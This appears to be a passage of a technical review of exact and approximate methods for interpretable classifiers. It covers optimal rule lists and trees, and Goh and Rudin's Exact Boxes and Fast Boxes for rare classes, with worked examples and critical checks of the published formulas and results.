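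With hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of examples, CORELS usually finds the optimal list within seconds and proves it optimal in about ten minutes. Angelino and colleagues say that MIP solvers in general can't match this. These times aren't directly comparable with ORL's 2 to 20 hours, though, because CORELS typically uses a much higher penalty per rule, and ORL's near-zero penalty leaves far more lists to rule out. In an example from Angelino and colleagues, each rule adds the same penalty as misclassifying 1 per cent of the data, so an optimal list has at most 50 rules, and each rule captures at least 1 per cent of the examples.

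### What the faster search gave up

Rudin and Ertekin warn that the bounds can fail if a user changes the objective or adds a constraint, although the freedom to do so is the main reason to use a MIP. In a falling rule list, for example, the estimated risk has to fall from each rule to the next, so that a doctor sees the patients in most danger first. Suppose rule A captures 10 patients, 9 of them positive, rule B captures 20 with 11 positive, and the default takes 20 with 10 positive. The risks are 90, 55 and 50 per cent. If A is deleted and its patients all drop to the default, the default's risk rises to 19 in 30, or 63 per cent, which is above B's. The shorter list is not a falling list, so the proof of Theorem 1 no longer works.

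According to *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026), falling lists therefore needed their own algorithms, and the two earlier ones could not guarantee an optimum. The paper's replacement, GRAVITree, extends the falling requirement to trees and again required new bounds. It penalizes each point where a tree branches into two further subtrees, and a high enough penalty turns every tree into a list. The trees had a lower test error than the lists on 18 of 21 datasets. However, these lists test one feature per rule, so they are weaker than those that ORL and CORELS build.

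Most later work on exact search has been on trees. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) sorts the methods into mixed-integer programs, logical solvers, dynamic programming and branch and bound. Two of them, OSDT and GOSDT, penalize larger trees and use strong pruning rules, much as CORELS does. Dynamic programming, which solves each subtree separately and stores the answer for reuse, has scaled best. STreeD, one such program, can find optimal trees four questions deep for 100,000 examples with about 250 yes/no features.

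Exact search can now also show whether a poor model results from the search method or from the model's form, a distinction Rudin and Ertekin wanted to be able to make. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026), which collects all near-optimal trees instead of one, reports three datasets on which no rule list comes within 10 per cent of a greedy tree's objective. On those datasets, the cause is the rule-list form, at least for lists that test one feature at a time.

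Vidal and Ferry describe logical-solver methods for rule lists that minimise the total number of conditions instead of the number of rules. Some work on lists has moved away from proofs of optimality. NeuRules, a 2025 method by Xu, Walter and Vreeken, learns the conditions, the rules and their order together by gradient descent, the gradual adjustment used to train neural networks. It doesn't need rules mined in advance, but it gives no proof that its answer is the best.

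### Whether more search pays off

Thomas Dietterich warned in 1995 that optimal trees would overfit, meaning that a thorough search would pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Several researchers have since repeated the warning. Others doubt that the extra search gains much. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) points out that greedy models are often optimal or nearly so when someone computes the optimum, and predicts that better search is unlikely to beat them consistently.

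*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison so far, covering 109 datasets. Some of the researchers developed STreeD, the optimal method tested, but the team tuned both methods and ran CART with and without a depth limit. At equal depths of three, four and five questions, optimal trees were 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 percentage points more accurate on new data. CART without a limit was marginally more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large. Much of the earlier disagreement arose because inventors of optimal methods had usually compared trees of equal depth, while sceptics had let CART grow larger trees.

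Van der Linden and colleagues found that Dietterich's worry about overfitting holds for untuned trees. On small datasets, optimal trees that used their full size limit did worse than greedy trees of the same depth. The problem disappeared when cross-validation chose the size, and on synthetic data with mislabelled examples the optimal trees were more accurate than CART, a greedy method, at every level of noise. When the data came from a tree with eight leaves, CART limited to the true depth stayed at 98 per cent accuracy however many examples it was trained on. Without the limit it reached 100 per cent, but needed 11 leaves.

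Exact search is therefore much more useful to someone who needs a small model than to someone who will accept a large tree. To be useful, it also has to finish, or at least start from a good solution. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) notes that a dynamic program stopped early can return a worse tree than a greedy method would.

All of this evidence concerns trees, but it suggests that the ORL experiments, which fixed C near zero, ran the method nearly untuned. Choosing C by cross-validation, as Rudin and Ertekin mention, would probably have produced shorter lists with little loss of test accuracy. On the Haberman data, however, test accuracy fell from 77.45 to 73.53 per cent as the lists shrank from eight rules to four, a difference of four predictions on 102 test patients.

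## Drawing boxes around a rare class

ORL maximises the number of correct predictions, which is a poor target when one class is much smaller than the other. Its average test accuracy on the Haberman data, 74.51 per cent, was the highest of any method. But 225 of the 306 patients survived, so a model that predicts survival for everyone scores 73.53 per cent.

Accuracy becomes more misleading as the imbalance ratio grows. This ratio is the number of majority-class examples divided by the number of minority-class examples. In abalone19, a dataset Goh and Rudin used, 32 of the 4,174 examples are positive, a ratio of 129. A model that labels every example negative is right 99.2 per cent of the time. A classifier that finds 20 of the 32 positives and raises 100 false alarms is far more useful, but it is right only 97.3 per cent of the time.

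Goh and Rudin therefore give a correct negative less weight than a correct positive. At a weight of 0.1, the trivial model scores 414.2 and the useful one 424.2. They use such a weight in both of their methods for building box drawing classifiers, Exact Boxes, which is a MIP, and Fast Boxes, which is an approximation for larger datasets. Goh's doctoral thesis, *Machine learning approaches to challenging problems* (2018), which Rudin co-supervised, describes both methods the same way.

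### Exact Boxes

Exact Boxes chooses the limits of K boxes to maximise

Σ₊ zᵢ + c_I Σ₋ zᵢ − c_E K

The first sum runs over the positive examples and the second over the negatives. The variable zᵢ is 1 if the classifier gets example i right, c_I is the weight on each negative, and c_E is the penalty for each box.

With n features, a positive example is inside a box if it passes 2n tests, one for each side. The program has a 0/1 variable for every test. For a lower limit l and an example with the value x, the variable t must satisfy

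M(t − 1) + ε ≤ x − l − v

Here M is a very large number, ε is a very small one, and v is a safety margin. If t is 1, x must exceed l by more than the margin. If t is 0, the left side is very negative and the constraint has no effect. The solver can therefore set t to 1 only when the example passes the test. Two more constraints combine the tests. The first requires 2n·w to be at most the number of tests passed, where w marks the example as inside a particular box. The second keeps z no greater than the sum of the w variables over all the boxes.

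Suppose a box runs from 2 to 6 on one feature and from 1 to 4 on another. A positive example at (3, 5) passes three of the four tests, so 4w can be at most 3 and w has to be 0. Unless another box contains the example, z is 0 as well. Raising the upper limit from 4 to 5.5 would let w and z equal 1, but each negative example the larger box takes in would add a penalty of c_I. The classifier gets a negative example right only if the example lies beyond at least one side of every box.

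The integer program treats the number of boxes, K, as a constant because K determines how many variables exist, although Goh and Rudin write that their objective does not fix the number of boxes. Within a single solve, the penalty c_E K is therefore the same for every solution and does not affect the result. To find the best number of boxes, a user has to solve the program for one box, two boxes and so on, and compare the scores. Each extra box adds a lot of computation, since a dataset of 846 examples and 18 features needs 30,456 test variables per box.

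### Fast Boxes

Fast Boxes starts with only the positive examples, which form the rare class. It rescales every feature to run from −1 to 1, sorts these examples into K clusters with k-means, a standard clustering method, and draws the tightest box around each cluster. Then it adjusts each side of each box separately.

For a lower side that starts at l₀, the method uses the examples at or below that side, together with those in the nearer half of the box. It moves the side to the value l that minimises

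Σ₊ e^(l − x) + c Σ₋ e^(x − l) + βl

The first sum covers the positives in the cluster and falls as the side moves away from them. The second sum, weighted by c, covers examples outside the cluster and rises as the side approaches or passes them. The last term favors a lower side, so a larger β gives a larger box.

To solve this, let P be the first sum and N the second, without its weight, both at the starting position, and let s = e^(l − l₀). The loss becomes Ps + cN/s + βl. Setting its derivative with respect to l to zero gives Ps − cN/s + β = 0, and multiplying by s gives a quadratic:

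Ps² + βs − cN = 0

Its positive root gives the new position:

l = l₀ + log[(−β + √(β² + 4cPN)) / 2P]

This is formula (27) in the paper, without some factors that cancel out and that Goh and Rudin include for numerical stability.

Suppose a single feature has positives at 0, 0.2 and 0.4, negatives at −0.5 and −0.8, and β = 0.1. The tight box runs from 0 to 0.4. Only the positives at 0 and 0.2 affect the lower side, since 0.4 is in the other half of the box. P is therefore 1 + e^(−0.2) = 1.819, and N is e^(−0.5) + e^(−0.8) = 1.056.

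| Weight c | Root s | Side moves to | Final position | Negatives inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.512 | −0.67 | just above −0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.735 | −0.31 | just above −0.5 | 0 |

The last step pushes each side out until it almost reaches the next negative. It also stops any side from moving inside the tight box. This step compares values on one feature only, so a negative that is far away on every other feature can still stop the side. If no examples lie beyond a side, the method moves it to the end of the feature's range and the description omits that limit.

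The quadratic also shows that the formula expands a box only if cN is less than P + β. When the positive class is rare, many negatives usually lie beyond each side and N is much larger than P, so most of the expansion has to come from β. Goh and Rudin choose β and K by cross-validation, and their plot for one simulated dataset includes values of β up to 200.

The printed formula seems to contain a sign error when there are several features. Goh and Rudin want examples that lie diagonally off a corner to count for less, but they add the sideways distance to the exponent, which makes those examples count for more. A negative example that lies 0.5 beyond the side and 1 away on another feature gets a weight of e^0.5 = 1.65. With a minus sign, it would get e^(−1.5) = 0.22. It is unclear from the paper which version the experiments used.

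The window-glass box from the first section is one of the resulting models. It came from a dataset with 17 positives among 214 pieces, and its full set of limits is:

| Feature | Limits |
|---|---|
| Refractive index | above 1.5161 |
| Magnesium | above 3.3301 |
| Aluminium | below 1.7897 |
| Silicon | below 73.0199 |
| Potassium | below 0.6199 |
| Calcium | "between 8.3101 and 2.3741" |
| Barium | below 2.6646 |
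| Sodium, iron | none |

The calcium limits are reversed, or one is a misprint, because no glass can have a calcium value both above 8.31 and below 2.37. Readers can easily spot this error, which is a small advantage of readable models.

### Fast Boxes on 37 datasets

Goh and Rudin compared Fast Boxes with eight other methods on 37 datasets, ten of them simulated, using ten-fold cross-validation. They measured AUH, the area under the convex hull of the ROC curve, which plots the share of positives a classifier finds against the share of negatives it wrongly flags. An AUH of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For each method except C4.5, an older relative of C5.0 with no setting for class weights, they trained a classifier at each weight from 0.1 to 1, and each classifier gave one point on the curve. Using AUH meant they didn't have to pick a single weight, but it scores a whole family of models,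 while a doctor or a bank would use only one.

Fast Boxes had the highest mean AUH, or shared it, on 12 datasets, six of them simulated. Its results on the 27 real datasets depend heavily on imbalance. The table below leaves out pima and vehicle1. These are unrelated datasets with different numbers of examples and features, but their rows of results match to four decimal places for every method except one, in the KDD version as well, so at least one row must be wrong. (The haberman and yeast1 rows also share two of their means, for random forests and C5.0.)

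| Imbalance ratio | Real datasets | Fast Boxes above CART | Above logistic regression | Above SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 | 13 | 8 | 7 | 12 |
| Under 4 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Fast Boxes compared best with the other methods on abalone19, the most imbalanced dataset, where it scored 0.688. CART came second with 0.538, and five of the methods scored exactly at chance. But on abalone918, which is also highly imbalanced, with an imbalance ratio of 16, Fast Boxes scored 0.717 and logistic regression 0.885. Goh and Rudin attribute the pattern to their assumption that positives cluster together, which they expect to fail when the classes are of similar size.

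They also counted trivial models. C4.5 and C5.0 produced only trivial models on three datasets, including abalone19. This supports their warning about ordinary tree programs, though C4.5 had no class weights. C5.0's figures are all multiples of 0.1 even though each is supposed to cover 100 models, which suggests that changing its weight had little effect. CART is a much stronger rival to Fast Boxes. It gave trivial models on only seven datasets, in at most 43 per cent of runs, while Fast Boxes gave some on 31 datasets, in up to 40 per cent of runs. The trivial models from Fast Boxes presumably predict the rare class for every example, since its boxes always contain the training positives.

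### Exact Boxes as a gold standard

Goh and Rudin argue that Fast Boxes is justified as an approximation if it comes close to Exact Boxes, their "gold standard". They ran Exact Boxes on eight of the smaller datasets. The table gives the mean test AUH.

| Dataset | Fast Boxes | Exact Boxes | CART | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vehicle2 | 0.9191 | 0.9496 | 0.9437 | 0.9837 |
| haberman | 0.5290 | 0.6632 | 0.6699 | 0.6898 |
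| yeast1 | 0.5903 | 0.7392 | 0.7641 | 0.7991 |
| glass0 | 0.7937 | 0.7977 | 0.8312 | 0.8636 |
| iris0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.998 |
| wisconsin | 0.8054 | 0.9726 | 0.9741 | 0.9735 |
| ecoli01 | 0.9433 | 0.9839 | 0.9840 | 0.9850 |
| glass1 | 0.6654 | 0.7922 | 0.7598 | 0.8057 |

By that test, the approximation fails on four of the eight datasets, where Fast Boxes trails by 0.13 to 0.17. However, all eight have an imbalance ratio below 3, and no comparison exists for the strongly imbalanced data that both methods are meant for.

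The standard is also uncertain. Each solve ran for 30 minutes, or up to 90 if the AUH was not competitive and the optimality gap was still above 1 per cent. The resulting box classifiers were good, but most were not proven optimal. To save time, Goh and Rudin also reused the number of boxes that cross-validation had chosen for Fast Boxes, which may not be the best number for Exact Boxes.

Among the readable methods in the paper, Exact Boxes ranks first or second on all eight datasets. The SVM beat it on seven of them. CART, a greedy method, beat it on five, though mostly by small margins. Goh and Rudin say that Exact Boxes was among the top performers of any kind on five datasets, meaning that it was not significantly worse than the best method in a sign test. With ten folds, a rival has to beat Exact Boxes on at least nine for the difference to count as significant.

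### The generalisation bound

Goh and Rudin also give a guarantee about performance on new cases. If the limits on feature j can take only Mⱼ values, fixed in advance, that feature has Mⱼ(Mⱼ − 1)/2 possible ranges, and the number of possible box classifiers is finite. A standard argument then bounds how much any of these classifiers' performance on new cases can differ from its performance on the training data.

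The printed version needs two repairs. Its "risk" is a sum over the examples, while the argument requires an average. It is also a score for correct predictions, and the bound says only that the future score will not be much higher than the training score. A user needs to know that it will not be much lower. The two-sided form covers both directions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average score on new cases differs from the average training score by at most

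√[(K Σⱼ log(Mⱼ(Mⱼ − 1)/2) − log K! + log(2/δ)) / 2m]

where m is the number of examples. Even the corrected bound says little about a rare class. For one box on data the size of abalone19, with nine features, 100 possible limits on each and δ = 0.05, it comes to about 0.10. The 32 positives contribute at most 32/4,174, or 0.008, to the average, so a classifier could miss all of them in future without violating the bound.

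### Other methods for boxes and rule sets

Exact methods for boxes existed before 2014, although Goh and Rudin do not cite them. In *The Maximum Box Problem and its Application to Data Analysis* (2002), Eckstein, Hammer and colleagues looked for the single box that holds the most positives and no negatives. They solved this NP-hard problem on nine datasets by branch and bound. In *Classifying negative and positive points by optimal box clustering*, Serafini extended the idea to the smallest set of boxes that covers every positive and no negative. Because this method allows no errors, noisy data can require many boxes. It needed 17 for 100 positives and 50 negatives scattered at random over a square. Exact Boxes can instead leave out a positive or include a negative.

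Serafini used column generation, which later became important for unions of rules. It creates only the boxes or rules that could improve the current solution, rather than listing every possible one. Rudin's next steps relied on mined rules instead. Bayesian Rule Sets, a 2017 method by Wang, Rudin and colleagues, picks from these by simulated annealing, a randomised search that gives no proof of optimality.

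Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018), in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, removed the mining step. Their program starts with a few rules and solves the problem without the whole-number requirement. The solution gives each positive example a weight, which is high when the current rules cover it poorly. A second integer program then searches for a rule whose positives have a total weight greater than the number of negatives it captures plus a penalty for its length. For example, a rule that covers positives with weights 1, 0.5 and 0.5, captures one negative and has a length penalty of 0.3 is worth adding, because 2 is more than 1.3. When no such rule remains, the relaxed solution gives a bound that holds over all possible rules, which was not possible in ORL because it used mined candidates.

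This guarantees an optimal solution on small datasets, with up to a couple of thousand examples and a few hundred yes/no features. On larger ones, Dash and colleagues use time limits and random samples, and give up that guarantee. Their method offered the best trade-off between accuracy and simplicity on seven of 15 datasets, while Bayesian Rule Sets and two other methods each did so on at most two. On a bank marketing dataset it matched the 90 per cent accuracy of RIPPER, a greedy rule learner, with about 10 rules and conditions in total against RIPPER's 56. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021) applies the same approach to rule sets with fairness requirements, and its method also stops without proof of optimality when time runs out.

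None of this work focuses on rare classes. Dash and colleagues mention that their objective could weight the two classes differently, but they do not try it. They also turn each numerical feature into yes/no conditions at its deciles, the values that divide the data into tenths, whereas Exact Boxes can put a limit anywhere. If only 1 per cent of the examples are positive, they may all fall between two neighbouring deciles of a feature, and a rule with decile limits cannot separate them from the negatives around them.

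In *MLIC*, Malioutov and Meel (2018) gave the problem to MaxSAT solvers, which look for the assignment of true and false values that minimises the total weight of violated logical conditions. The user fixes the number of clauses, and the solver minimises the length of the rule plus a penalty for each error. On five of nine datasets, the average run took 2,000 seconds. One of these was adult, a census dataset in which about 76 per cent of people belong to the larger class. MLIC scored 75.5 per cent on it, no better than always predicting the larger class, while RIPPER scored 85.2 per cent.

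Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, had the same difficulty with a MIP that builds a fixed number of rules at once. On the adult dataset, its accuracy stayed at 76.07 per cent for the first 15 minutes and reached 80.28 per cent after two hours. When they started the solver from RIPPER's rules, it reached 84.75 per cent in five minutes. When they also removed 70 per cent of the connections that RIPPER had not used, it reached 85.52 per cent after two hours. On nine smaller datasets, the method matched or beat CART, RIPPER and two other rule learners, but Pammer and colleagues call scalability its main limitation.

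Much of their speed comes from deleting constraints that the objective makes unnecessary. If the objective rewards correctly classified positives, the program needs a constraint to keep the variable that marks a positive as correct from being 1 when the positive is misclassified, but it doesn't need another to force the variable to 1 when the classification is right. Exact Boxes includes both kinds of constraint for every test, so the same pruning would probably shrink it considerably.

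Other recent work does not use exact optimisation. Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, use approximate algorithms that guarantee how many examples the rules will cover, but not that the rule set is the best. *Fully Explainable Classification Models Using Hyperblocks* (2025) uses boxes with numerical limits and focuses on merging and simplifying them, because its method tends to produce too many.

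For exact methods, the number of data points remains the main obstacle. *Exact Hyper-Rectangular Clustering via Adaptive Subset Selection* (2024), which groups unlabelled points into boxes, notes that only some points are needed to define an optimal solution. Goh and Rudin had suggested a similar shortcut for Exact Boxes, in which the program is first solved with only the negatives that are close to a positive on at least one feature, and the result is then used as a starting point for the full problem.
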